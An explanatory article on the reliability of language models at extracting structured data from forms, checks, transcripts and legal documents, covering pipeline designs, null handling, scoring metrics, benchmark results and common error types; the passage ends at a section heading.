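# Reliability of language models in extracting data from official and legal documents

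## What is document extraction, and how is it done?

Document extraction means finding stated facts in a document and writing them into named fields, such as a date of birth or a contract value, so that a database can store them. For decades, clerks did this by reading and typing. Public bodies, courts and law offices now use language models for part of this work. These are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to instructions. Extraction is narrower than summarising a document or answering questions about it, because a list called a schema sets the fields in advance, with the type and format of each. The document may not state a value for every field.

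In an invented example, Jhon Tavares applies to his city for help with the rent, using a form with five fields. He fills in his name, his date of birth (04/03/1986, meaning 4 March), the date of signing (11/09/2026) and his monthly rent (€742.50). He leaves the fifth field, number of children, blank. He posts the form, and a clerk scans it.

### From the scan to the database

A scan is an image, so it contains pixels rather than letters. Optical character recognition (OCR) software can convert the image into text. Alternatively, a vision-language model, which is a language model that accepts images, can read the page directly without a separate transcript.

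How well a model extracts data from OCR text depends a lot on whether the text keeps the page's layout. If the two date boxes on Tavares's form sit side by side with their labels above them, plain OCR text may run "Date of birth Date of signing 04/03/1986 11/09/2026", and the model has to work out which date belongs to which label. Some OCR software pads the text with spaces to keep the columns aligned. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of text by testing 20 models on 1,777 US government forms with invented entries. Keeping the layout raised the share of correct fields by 3 to 18 percentage points, more than any other single change of input. The text came from clean digital files, so the gain is due to layout alone and not to more accurate character recognition.

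The system then sends the model a prompt: an instruction, the schema, and the document as text or image. The VAREX prompt is only a few lines long. It asks for data matching the schema, includes the rule "Return null for fields you cannot find", and asks for the answer in JSON, a plain-text format that puts each field name beside its value. A correct answer for Tavares would be:

```
{
  "name": "Jhon Tavares",
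  "date_of_birth": "1986-03-04",
  "signing_date": "2026-09-11",
  "monthly_rent": 742.50,
  "number_of_children": null
}
```

Even this small record took some judgement. The model had to read 04/03 as 4 March, not 3 April, and keep the spelling "Jhon". *Problem Solved?* (Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst, 2025), a study of design choices in extraction, reports cases where models replaced an uncommon name with its more common form.

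Most systems also need answers in a form that other software can always read, which structured output is designed to provide. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of candidates. In structured output mode, the provider's software converts the schema into a grammar and, at every step, removes the candidates that would break it. OpenAI promises in its *Structured Outputs* guide that answers will always follow the schema, unless the model refuses a request on safety grounds or the answer is cut off by a length limit. This promise covers only the form of the answer, so if a document gives the rent as 742.50, an answer of 724.50 would still fit the schema.

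Models can also fail to produce valid output when the schema is large, though a five-field form is far below the size where this happens. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on 35 documents, with schemas of up to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts produced valid output. With structured output switched on, only 77 did, partly because the providers' systems rejected some schemas.

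The remaining steps use ordinary office software. Validation rules check the record, for instance that no signature is dated before the signer's birth. Some systems attach a confidence score, a number meant to rank outputs by how likely they are to be right. A person may then review some or all of the records. For example, the system in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which processes handwritten cognitive and behavioural assessment forms, accepts outputs that agree with each other and sends only conflicting or ambiguous ones to a human. Finally, the database stores the record, and the scan goes to an archive.

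### A value, a blank and a missing field

The empty box is the hardest of Tavares's five fields to record properly. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between a field that holds a value, a field that holds an explicit null, which marks it as empty, and a field that is missing from the output. JSON Schema's *null* entry also says that null is not equivalent to absence.

The benefits office needs to respond differently to these states. If the field is null, someone should write to Tavares and ask. If it is missing, the extraction went wrong and someone should run it again. A 0 records that he has no children, which he never said.

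A model can return null for a field only if whoever wrote the schema allowed it. OpenAI's mode requires every field to be present. In the developer forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema*, a user who ran into this rule got a workaround from the company's documentation, which is to give an optional field a type that permits null alongside its normal type. If the office declares "number of children" only as a whole number, the software rules out null, and the model has to return a number even when the document doesn't contain one. Zero is the obvious choice. A better model would not prevent this fabrication.

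A null can mean either that the applicant wrote nothing or that the model could not find or read what he wrote. The VAREX prompt uses null for anything the model cannot find. The prompt in *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of extraction systems on synthetic bank checks, uses an empty string for unreadable fields. Neither prompt has separate codes for "blank" and "illegible", so an office that wants to treat them differently has to add a field to record which applies.

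### How to score an extraction

Testers score a system by comparing its output with the ground truth, the values they take as correct.

| Field | On the form | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Jhon Tavares | Jhon Tavares | right |
| Date of birth | 04/03/1986 | 1986-03-04 | right |
| Signing date | 11/09/2026 | 2026-09-11 | right |
| Monthly rent | 742.50 | 724.50 | wrong |
| Number of children | blank | 0 | wrong |

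Precision is the share of extracted items that are right. The system returned five values and three are right, so precision is 60%. Recall is the share of items present that the system extracted correctly. The form states four values and the system got three, so recall is 75%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

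Field accuracy, the share of fields that are right, is three out of five, or 60%. Document accuracy is the share of documents with every field right, so this form counts as a failure. If the system had returned null for the children, precision would rise to 75% and field accuracy to 80%. Recall would not change, because it counts only items that are in the document.

Document accuracy falls further below field accuracy as forms get longer. For example, a system might get 99% of fields right on forms with 20 fields. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one field doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the chance of getting a whole form right is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. A thousand such forms would have about 200 wrong fields, spread across about 182 forms.

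Errors often have a common cause, though. A faint scan, for example, can ruin half a page. If the same 200 errors came in groups of five, they would affect 40 forms, and 96% of forms would be error-free. Spreading the errors as thinly as possible, one to a form, would make little difference, as 80% of forms would still be error-free.

In real results, errors show some clustering within the same forms. On the VAREX forms, which had a median of 11 fields, GPT-4o got 94.8% of fields right. If errors were independent, about 56% of 11-field forms would be perfect, but the actual share of perfect forms was 64.3%. Part of that gap may reflect forms of unequal length. A caseworker who decides claims on the whole record would still find an error in about one form in three, which is hard to guess from the field accuracy alone.

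F1 can overstate a system's reliability even more. In the check study by Patel and colleagues, GPT-5 had the highest F1 of the commercial systems, 0.928, but got all four fields right on only 41.7% of checks. GPT-4.1, reading the images directly, had a lower F1 (0.909) and got more checks entirely right (45.4%). One reason is that the score pools all four fields. Each check came from one of three banks, and every commercial system named the bank almost perfectly, which offset poor results on dates. The other reason is that F1 combines precision and recall, so high recall can offset low precision. GPT-4.1's dates had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of about 1, which gives an F1 of 0.79, although about a third of the dates it returned were wrong.

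The rule for what counts as a match also affects the score. Colakoglu and colleagues raised average F1 from 0.650 to 0.791 by tuning each stage of a text-based pipeline. Some of the improvement was real, since standardizing dates, names and spacing raised the average to 0.734 by itself. But the tuned setup also switched from exact matching to fuzzy matching, which accepts strings that are similar enough, and that switch alone raised the score of unchanged outputs to 0.733. So a good part of the 14-point gain comes from more lenient scoring. They checked fuzzy matches by hand and found 98% of them equivalent in meaning. That is reassuring for names but less so for amounts of money, because a rent of 742.50 misread as 142.50 differs in only one of six characters and would pass their similarity threshold of 0.8.

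### Three designs in use

Systems differ mainly in which component reads the document. The models compared below date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced many of them, so the rankings will go out of date sooner than the general kinds of strengths and weaknesses.

The older design is OCR followed by a language model. It produces a transcript that staff can check when a field is wrong, to see whether the OCR misread the page or the model picked the wrong item. It was also much cheaper for a time. At November 2024 prices, Colakoglu and colleagues paid $0.40 to run their tuned test with GPT-4o on text and $4.76 with GPT-4 Vision on images, though the vision model scored higher (0.90 against 0.80). The price gap has since narrowed considerably. Patel and colleagues put the cost per document at $0.003 for OCR plus GPT-4.1 and $0.004 for GPT-4.1 on images.

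The weakness of this design is that OCR errors are passed on to the model. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark of extraction from noisy documents, found that in many combinations of model and dataset, OCR errors made it harder to extract the exact value than to identify the field. In Tavares's case, the model would still identify which number is the rent, but it would copy the misread amount, 142.50, from the transcript.

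Extraction also suffers when OCR loses a document's layout. Schubert and Bießmann (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, tested freely available systems on 100 academic transcripts from applicants to a German master's programme. A course counted as correct only if its subject area, name, grade and credits all matched. Under this strict rule, the best OCR pipeline tied with the best vision-language model at an F1 of 0.509, and most other OCR pipelines did far worse. The best pipeline used MinerU, an OCR tool that explicitly marked the cells of each table. Schubert and Bießmann concluded that the structure of the OCR text mattered at least as much as the capability of the model processing it.

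A vision-language model used alone reads the page image directly, without a transcript. This leaves fewer parts to maintain and lets the model see the layout of boxes and columns. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on two sets of real business documents at the software company SAP. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached an average F1 of 76.8 (out of 100) from images alone, 74.1 from OCR text and 75.6 from both together. The result depends heavily on the model, as Claude 3 Opus scored 50.1 from images and 70.1 from text. In the paper's error analysis, images alone led to more misread characters but less confusion about which item belonged in which field.

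Image quality is the other risk. When Barzelay and colleagues cut the resolution of their forms to a quarter, field accuracy fell by 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29 points for GPT-4o. The choice of model therefore matters for an office with a backlog of old faxes.

The third design is a hybrid pipeline, which combines a language model with OCR, fixed rules or other software and gives each the pages it handles best. In a benefits office, fixed rules could read the rent from its box on the standard form, while a model reads a landlord's letter. The argument for this design is that many documents repeat the same format. Wang and Shen (2025), in *Hybrid OCR-LLM Framework for Enterprise-Scale Document Information Extraction Under Copy-heavy Task*, generated Chinese documents, each holding 10 to 30 pairs of names and identity numbers, and tested many combinations of tools on them. In their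 fastest method, the model only identifies which table cells hold the names and numbers, and a conventional program copies the contents. On page images, this took 0.6 seconds per document with an F1 of 0.997, compared with 33.9 seconds and an F1 of 0.999 for a vision-language model reading the same images.

A program that copies a cell cannot invent a value, though it can copy the wrong cell or repeat an OCR mistake. When the language model matched names to numbers itself, F1 on office files was 0.969, but only 54% to 59% of documents were entirely correct.

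Rule-dependent methods are brittle. The same cell-copying method scored zero on images when it used a different OCR engine. MinerU, whose explicit table markup did best in the German test, also scored zero on PDFs with one of the rule-dependent methods, because its markup did not suit the next step. Rules can fail even on documents that follow a template. Patel and colleagues' rules-only system, which combined OCR with hand-written text patterns, reached an F1 of 0.395 on their checks and got no check entirely right. Wang and Shen therefore recommend detecting the file format first, using cell-copying where the structure is reliable, and keeping a vision-language model for degraded images.

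Splitting extraction into stages can also help with long documents. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) reports 87.27% accuracy for its best combination of OCR and a vision-language model, which clearly outperformed giving the model the whole PDF.

### Why an error in a record is different

Someone who asks a chatbot a question sees the answer, may notice a mistake, and can ask again. Tavares didn't ask anything, and if the system stores his rent as 724.50, the benefit calculation uses that figure, and so may next year's renewal and any other office that draws on the same database. Wang and Shen point out that small OCR errors or model inconsistencies can also introduce systematic faults across entire datasets. For example, a rule that misreads one rent box will misread the same box on every form of that type.

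Tavares will probably never see the field. He gets a letter with a plausible monthly amount, so he has no reason to suspect that two digits were swapped. The 0 under "number of children" is even harder to catch. The office would have written to ask him if that field had been null, but it has no reason to ask about a 0. If he does have children, he may go without money he could have claimed.

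## How accurate are models on test documents?

GPT-5 got 4.0% of fields right in one study from early 2026 and 97.9% on one dataset in another. Both studies tested the same model, so the gap comes from the documents, schemas and scoring rules. An office can therefore learn little from the headline figure alone about how a model would do on its own forms.

### The 4.6% pass rate in ExtractBench

The lower figure comes from ExtractBench, which Ferguson and colleagues built at Contextual AI, a company that sells AI systems for working with business documents. Its 35 PDFs have 2,076 pages in total, and three annotators spent 67.9 hours recording 12,867 correct values by hand. Each of the five document types has its own schema. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on every document.

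| Document type | Documents | Fields in schema | Valid outputs | Fields passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 5 | 12 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 10 | 13 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 6 | 16 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 7 | 31 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| US financial filings | 7 | 369 | 0 of 42 | 0% |
| All | 35 | | 107 of 210 | 4.6% |

The overall pass rate is 4.6% (844 of 18,516 fields). Every field has equal weight, and 84% of the fields come from seven financial filings. No model returned valid output for any of these filings, and invalid output scores zero on every field. Without the filings, the pass rate is 28.0%.

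Some of the invalid files also had trivial causes. Of the 103 failed attempts, 41 returned nothing usable and 11 hit limits on the length of the input or output. Another 20 failed because the credit agreements exceeded Anthropic's limit of 100 pages per PDF. The four models that could open those agreements passed 84% of the fields in them. The remaining 31 attempts failed because of a stray comma before a closing bracket, which strict software rejects but a short script could remove. Twenty of those 31 were for the financial filings, which used the largest schema, so nearly half of the 42 attempts at that schema failed because of a comma and nobody scored the values they contained.

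The scoring is also harsh on lists, because a list of athletes and their results counts as a single field and can fail even when most of its entries are right. That is why the sports results have one of the lowest pass rates despite having the highest share of valid output.

Ferguson and colleagues also give a much higher figure for valid outputs alone, with 72.9% of fields correct. They warn that this sample is biased because the attempts that produced valid output tended to be the easier ones. GPT-5, for instance, had the highest accuracy on valid output (80.4%), but ten of its 13 valid files were credit agreements, the easiest type. The valid files also contained 1,874 fields, of which 844 passed. That is only 45%, so the 72.9% must have been calculated some other way. I would trust neither number as an estimate for a new set of documents.

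Contextual AI has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models struggle with this work, but it did not enter any of its own products, and it published the documents and scoring code.

### Why structured output lowered validity

Turning on structured output in ExtractBench lowered the share of valid files from 51% to 37%, mainly because each provider supports only part of JSON Schema. Google may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, according to its documentation, and Anthropic's service rejected schemas above a certain complexity.

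All three providers rejected the résumé schema, so the models produced no valid résumé files, down from 26 when the schema was in the prompt. This accounts for most of the net loss of 30 files. The two Claude models ended up with valid output only for the sports results.

Where providers did accept the schema, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. The share of fields GPT-5.2 passed rose from 6% to 51% on the research papers, while GPT-5's share fell from 87% to 70% on the credit agreements. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following a grammar over thousands of tokens may draw attention away from the document, and that a model in this mode cannot skip difficult parts. They did not test either idea, and each figure comes from a single run on six or ten documents.

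A rejected schema is a fairly safe failure for an office because it shows up on the first request. A mode that accepts the schema but returns more wrong values would be worse.

### Valid format and wrong values

In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) looked for this effect in far more documents and with much smaller schemas. They used 995 everyday office emails: IT support requests, sick notes, project extensions, conference registrations and equipment loans. GPT-4o made up a record for each email and then wrote the email to contain its facts, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. They tested 22 open models, which an office can run on its own computers without sending personal data to a provider, and GPT-4o for comparison.

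The five prompting strategies differ in whether the prompt includes the schema with a worked example, and in whether the software's format setting is off, requires only valid JSON, or enforces the full schema. The table adds up the results for all models, with roughly 22,000 attempts per row.

| Schema and example in prompt | Format setting | Emails fully correct | Wrong or extra values | Missing values | Emails with no usable output |
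|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any JSON | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| No | Full schema | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Yes | Off | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Yes | Any JSON | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Yes | Full schema | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

The results in the first row are poor because the models had to guess which fields to fill. The third and last rows show the effect of enforcing the schema on top of a good prompt. Unusable output fell from 1,597 emails to 18, and missing values fell by more than half. But wrong or extra values rose by almost half, and slightly fewer emails came out fully correct.

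Part of that rise comes from how wrong values were counted. An email with no usable output adds no wrong values to the count, so getting usable output from 1,579 such emails was bound to add some. Results for single models are more convincing. DeepSeek-R1 14B already had almost no unusable output, yet its fully correct emails fell from 433 to 364 when the software enforced the schema. For GPT-4o, the number of emails with at least one error rose from 473 to 555.

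The types of error also changed. With enforcement, the share of DeepSeek-R1 14B's flawed emails that had a missing value fell from 7.7% to 0.5%, and every flawed email had a wrong value. More of the errors were like the invented 0 in Tavares's form, and fewer were like the blank. Tenckhoff and colleagues describe this as a shift from repairing the format to checking the meaning. A program can easily handle the format, since it only has to look for a broken file or an empty field.

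GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, ranked highest. Both had a combined F1 of 0.96 but got only about half of the emails entirely right, even though most emails held no more than seven values. Some of these misses may be harmless. For example, the support tickets have a free-text field for describing the fault, and a description in different words would count as a deviation. Larger models did not always rank higher, as Gemma 3 12B placed above two of the three models with 70 billion parameters.

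### A strict test on student transcripts

Gemma 3 27B tied for first on the clean emails but had an F1 of 0.015 when Schubert and Bießmann gave it images of academic transcripts. The score was probably this low because its output did not fit the schema, which they counted as a complete failure.

Their August 2026 test is closer to public work than the others because the transcripts are real and EU law classifies this use as high-risk. They compared 35 configurations of open software: six OCR programs, each combined with five sizes of the language model Qwen3, and five vision-language models used alone. Only four configurations had an F1 above 0.5, with the best at 0.509, and about three quarters were below 0.25.

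These numbers look worse than they would under the field-by-field scoring of most other tests, because a course counts as right only if all four of its entries match exactly, apart from capital letters. One sample transcript lists Operating Systems with a B, 3.0 credits for theory and 1.0 for practical work. Under the test's rules, the correct answer is the first credit figure. A system that reasonably added the two and answered 4.0 would get no credit for the other three entries. The wrong row would lower precision, and the missing correct row would lower recall. The ground truth also keeps spacing errors and wrong characters from the original, so a model that corrected a misprint would lose the row too.

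Small error rates add up across a row, as they do across a whole form. If a system found every course and got each entry right 85% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all four entries right in $0.85^4$, or 52%, of rows. A system with an F1 of about 0.5 can therefore still read single entries fairly well.

Strictness is only part of the explanation. When Schubert and Bießmann also scored the outputs without the grades, which were harder than the credits, F1 rose by less than 0.01 in some cases and more than 0.1 in others. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in the other entries. The systems had to decide which courses count as computer science or mathematics, which takes some judgement as well as copying.

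The choice of OCR program greatly affected accuracy. With the largest Qwen3 model, F1 was 0.509 on text from MinerU and 0.112 on text from EasyOCR, which outputs loose blocks of text. MinerU with a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.427, while the best score for any other OCR program with a 235-billion-parameter model was 0.324. In this test, an office with a weak pipeline would have gained more from changing its OCR software than from using a larger model.

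Schubert and Bießmann attribute MinerU's lead to the way it keeps the layout, but that is probably only part of the reason. PP-StructureV3, another OCR program in the test, marks tables with the same kind of tags but scored only 0.179, so table markup isn't enough by itself. The programs may also differ in how well they find tables or recognise characters, and the study did not separate these effects. The VAREX experiment in the previous section changed the layout and kept the characters the same, so it is better evidence that layout helps, and it found smaller gains.

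### High field accuracy on Cleanlab's datasets

The 97.9% for GPT-5 comes from *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026). Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which supplies software for finding errors in model output, and the paper introduces the company's scoring method. They built four datasets of plain text, with no scans, and ran five models on them. The table shows field accuracy, then document accuracy, for three of the models.

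| Dataset | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 92.2% / 58.0% | 94.9% / 70.0% | 93.5% / 62.4% |
| Personal details in messages | 96.6% / 26.0% | 97.9% / 46.0% | 97.9% / 44.0% |
| Insurance claims | 75.0% / 33.3% | 76.7% / 30.0% | 77.5% / 30.0% |
| Facts about data tables | 86.3% / 45.0% | 95.6% / 76.0% | 96.4% / 77.0% |

The personal details have the highest field accuracy, at 97.9%, but nearly the lowest document accuracy. Both results follow from the schema, which has 56 fields, from eye colour to Bitcoin address, of which a short message fills only a few. The sample message that Goh and Mueller print, a receipt for a course fee, fills four. A program that returned null for every field would get the other 52 right, or 93%, so 97.9% is less impressive than it seems. It also leaves about 1.2 wrong fields per message, which is why more than half of the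 messages contain an error.

Official forms often have many optional boxes, so accuracy scores on them are likely inflated in the same way. A separate score for the filled fields would be useful.

On the insurance claims, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a document accuracy of only 40%, although the schema has just four fields. Each field is a group of details, such as everything about the policy, and a single wrong detail can make the whole group wrong. The dataset also seems to be very small. All the document accuracies are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 claims, so Gemini's lead over GPT-5 would be three claims.

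No model was the most accurate on all four datasets, and the cheap GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate as the larger models on some of them. Cleanlab benefits if customers believe that models make scattered errors worth paying to detect, but the accuracies are easy to check because the data is public.

### Errors in the ground truth

All of these scores depend on the answer key being correct. Goh and Mueller built their own datasets after finding that many apparent model errors in older benchmarks were really errors in the answer key. Every public dataset they looked at had a substantial number of wrong or inconsistent labels. They don't give an error rate, but their examples are clear enough.

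One message in a dataset of personal details asks the recipient to send answers before "the examination date, 18/01/1960". The ground truth wrongly records this as a date of birth, so a model loses a point for correctly leaving the date of birth empty and gains one for repeating the annotator's mistake. In a dataset of financial texts, one sentence labels Louisiana a "geopolitical entity" and another labels Texas a "location", so a model that labels states consistently can't get both right.

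In a third example, from a set of lease contracts, one lease has a term of five years, "from January 1, 2009 to December 31, 2014". Those dates are six years apart, and the registration certificate in the same file gives the end date as December 31, 2013. An office would want the system to flag this conflict, but the ground truth accepts only the 2014 date, and a model that gives it without comment is scored as correct.

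Labeling errors matter most when models are accurate. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system scores about 97%, and a difference between 96% and 97% means very little. On the Berlin transcripts, where most scores are below 0.25, a few bad labels would hardly change the results.

Correcting the labels can also introduce bias. Goh and Mueller used frontier models and manual inspection to find the errors. Reviewers are more likely to notice a wrong label when a model's answer differs from it, and can miss one when the models make the same mistake. The cleaned datasets are probably much better than the originals, but may slightly overstate the accuracy of the models that helped to clean them.

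### What newer models still get wrong

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those above. LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction service called LlamaExtract, has published two benchmarks that include newer models. For one benchmark, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (July 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 documents. It is also called *ExtractBench* but is unrelated to Contextual AI's benchmark. Some of the systems were coding agents, which are models that can write and run programs and reread the document as often as they need.

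Every model failed on large schemas in February, but a coding agent running GPT-5.5 completed all 18 bundles of US income tax returns in the July set, which have more than 1,300 fields each. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 failed on the same returns, and Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing even for a tax form with 152 fields.

Models can also leave out most of the data in a long document. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 of 87.9 (out of 100) on documents of up to ten pages, but 27.9 on those of more than 50. Its precision on the long ones was still 83.7%, but its recall was 26.5%, so most of what it returned was right, but it stopped long before the end of the list. On tables of more than a thousand rows, every vision-language model that had to answer in a single call scored below 10. A spot check can easily miss this failure because the extracted rows look fine, but comparing the number of rows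 with the document would catch it.

Scores were higher on ordinary forms. On 194 dense forms, including Texas oil and gas filings and customs entries, the GPT-5.5 agent had an F1 of 95.1 and the Opus 4.8 agent 81.1. As with Cleanlab's personal details, blank boxes raise these scores, because when a box is empty, either a null or a missing field in the output counts as correct.

*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and 16 other systems on 100 synthetic documents. Length no longer seems to be much of a problem for the two leading agents, which both had an F1 above 97 on 22 documents with about 5,500 values each. Document accuracy, the share of documents a system got entirely right, was much lower over the whole set, at 61% for Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

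LlamaIndex deliberately made the documents hard by running pilot systems on each one and adding difficulties when too many succeeded, so these numbers don't predict accuracy on everyday paperwork. Some of those pilot systems were also among the systems tested, and each system tried each document only once. The results do show that current models fail mostly at applying rules set out in the document itself.

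One of the documents is a report of share holdings followed by several amendments. According to a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all earlier tables, and the third amendment has the restatement box ticked on its cover. The correct value for one holding is thus 164,865, from the last table. A system that misses the tick returns 181,170 from the first table, along with other outdated entries, and can get 308 of 3,986 fields wrong through this one mistake. The wrong values all appear in the document, so a check that only searches the page for each number would pass them. Public files with amended applications or corrected returns have the same structure.

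The best results also take time and money. Zhang, Xu and colleagues allowed three hours per document. With a limit of 30 minutes, Opus 5.5 would have got 51 documents right instead of 61. Opus 5.5 cost 41 cents per page and GPT-6 Astra cost 95 cents, so processing a backlog of 100,000 such pages would cost about $41,000 or $95,000. GPT-6 Luna, a small model that cost about one cent per page, didn't get any document entirely right.

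LlamaIndex has an interest in these comparisons because they include its own service, which came first in July and third in November. In July, the ground truth for many of the real documents was also based on agreement between several extraction systems, which may favour similar systems. There is stronger evidence for the general models' weaknesses than for the ranking, because Contextual AI had found the same problems with large schemas and long lists five months earlier, using different documents and hand-made ground truth.

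## What kinds of error do they make?

Errors can enter at every stage between the scan and the database. The table lists them in pipeline order, with invented examples from Tavares's form and a long lease he sends with it. The last column shows what a clerk could notice in the stored record without opening the scan.

| Error | Example | Can a clerk notice it in the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread character | A rent of 742.50 becomes 142.50 | Only if the amount looks implausible |
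| Lost layout | The two dates swap fields | Yes, because he signs before he is born |
| Input cut off | The lease gives the rent on page 30, but the model receives 20 pages | Only as a blank, which could be correct |
| Omission | The model skips the signing date | Only as a blank, which could be correct |
| Wrong-instance error | The deposit goes into the rent field | Rarely |
| Fabrication | An empty box for children becomes 0 | No |
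| Wrong format or unit | The yearly rent goes into the monthly field | Often, because it is 12 times too high |
| Misapplied rule | The office excludes heating from the rent, but the model includes it | No |
| Broken output | The last bracket is missing | Yes, because software can't read the file |

### Misread characters and invented text

Conventional OCR mostly misreads the shapes of characters, so its errors are often obvious. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) tests a pipeline that answers questions about documents and cites its evidence by printed labels. Rendering the same pages at 72 dots per inch, with a stamp across them, cut the answer score from 0.825 to 0.244. The evidence score fell from 1 to 0 because the OCR software turned labels such as "b06:" into strings like "0%:". A clerk would recognize "0%:" in a reference number as an error.

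A vision-language model also uses its knowledge of language to predict what a page probably says. This helps with a faint letter in a common word, but it can lead the model to output a guess instead of the text on the page. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models with conventional OCR software on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, scanned from microfilm. The best model, Qwen 3.6, had a median character error rate of 1.72%, against 11.86% for Tesseract, a long-established OCR program. Qwen 3.6's mean error rate was much higher than its median, at 11.17%, which suggests that it did very badly on a few pages.

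The models' mistakes were also harder to spot. Where a patch had no readable text, most models wrote plausible words, even when the prompt told them not to invent text and to mark unreadable passages as illegible. Different models wrote different words for the same patch, so the words probably came from patterns in the training data rather than from the film.

In lists of names, models sometimes added people who were not on the page, even when the list was easy to read. They also replaced the names of people and countries with others, mostly in clearly legible passages. Historians and human rights investigators use this archive to establish who did what, so a replaced name could connect the wrong person to an event.

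The character error rate barely changes when a model swaps one surname for another. If a model changes "Gómez" to "López" on a page of 2,000 characters, only two characters are wrong, an error rate of 0.1%, but the surname field is wrong and the record now identifies a different person.

Gardella and colleagues describe examples without counting them, so their study shows that these errors happen but not how often. For privacy reasons, they tested only models that run locally, not the strongest commercial ones, which may leave more blanks. In *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of barely legible text in video frames, GPT-5 returned nothing for 14.5% of the hardest frames and GPT-6 Astra for 7.4%. A blank is usually safer than a guess, but these figures don't measure how much the models guessed on the other frames.

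Training on similar images can reduce both invented and missed words. In the same study, a small 4-billion-parameter model at first read 57% of words correctly, missed 24%, and inserted 1.83 extra words for every real one. After training, it read 70% correctly, missed 15%, and inserted 0.80. Much of the insertion figure comes from a few outputs that repeated themselves endlessly, so it overstates how often a typical output contains invented words.

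To score a model fairly when it leaves characters blank, testers need to know which characters a careful reader could still make out. An ordinary benchmark lists the original text as the answer, so a model can gain points for guessing a digit that nobody could read. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a benchmark that labels which characters are still legible in identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated damage such as blur.

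### Tick boxes

Models can misread ticked boxes, because a tick's meaning depends on its position on the page. *Unchecked and Overlooked* (Turski, Chiliński and Borchmann, 2025) tests models on 579 questions about ticked boxes in 88 public documents. The best model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, scored 83.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 66.7, while people scored 97.5. Newer models probably do better, but the paper's examples show how this kind of error arises.

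Models can misread which option on a form is marked. On one form, the "No" box is crossed for a question about whether additional tasking is required, but GPT-4o and Gemini answered "Yes". On a job form, the tick for "Master's" sits between "Bachelor's" and "Master's", and GPT-4o chose "Bachelor's". For a question about the uses of a report, both GPT-4o and Gemini listed all four printed options, ticked or not. A rule that accepts only one answer could catch a list like that on a single-choice question. It would not catch the other two mistakes, because "Yes" and "Bachelor's" are both permitted values.

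Some pipelines first use separate software to find the checkboxes, and it can fail too. A detector in *AutoFormBench* (2026) missed 51% of the checkboxes on its test forms. It also tended to detect checkboxes where there were none, possibly because stamps, printed tick marks and the corners of table cells look similar. If the detector misses a box, the rest of the pipeline may treat the question as unanswered.

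### Missing pages and omitted values

A model can't extract a value from a page it never receives. Developers sometimes cut long documents to fit a length limit or save money, as happened with a tool that reviewed US veterans' contracts in 2025. The model may then return null or fill the field with a similar value from an earlier page. The cut is hard to detect from the extracted record alone, but the office can find it by comparing the number of pages sent with the number in the file.

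Models also skip text they did receive. Gardella and colleagues found passages missing from the beginning, middle and end of pages. In other cases a model started well and then repeated the same few characters until it stopped, often where the page had a long row of dots. Many paper forms have rows of dots for people to write on, so offices may see this error often.

Checking a model's output against a schema can remove bad entries, but it does not restore values that the model left out. *ArticleMiner* (2026) tested systems that extract data from scientific papers. On one dataset, open models had a precision of 79% to 88% but a recall of only 10% to 43%.

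### Values from the wrong place

Official documents often contain several values of the same type, and a model has to choose the right one for the field. Patel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones from bank checks. Its recall was 0.99, but it tended to list everything on the check that looked like a date.

Small Qwen models trained on similar checks matched or beat the commercial systems on this field, because they had learned to copy the one relevant area. All the checks came from three banks, though, so a model trained this way might do worse on an unfamiliar layout.

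Words can mislead a model in the same way. When GPT-4.1 mini was given a message from Goh and Mueller about a "sex education seminar", it entered "sex" in the field for a person's sex. In a sentence of about 20 words about a company called Crestview selling "its stake in us", the same model made a wrong-instance error by recording "us" as a location, and an omission by leaving the company field empty.

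A language model that checks the finished record can also miss wrong-instance errors. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tested this by swapping two columns and some rows in a table of data from ten research sources. When a model checked the table against the sources, it approved all 40 misplaced entries and gave page numbers for them.

### Invented values on clean text

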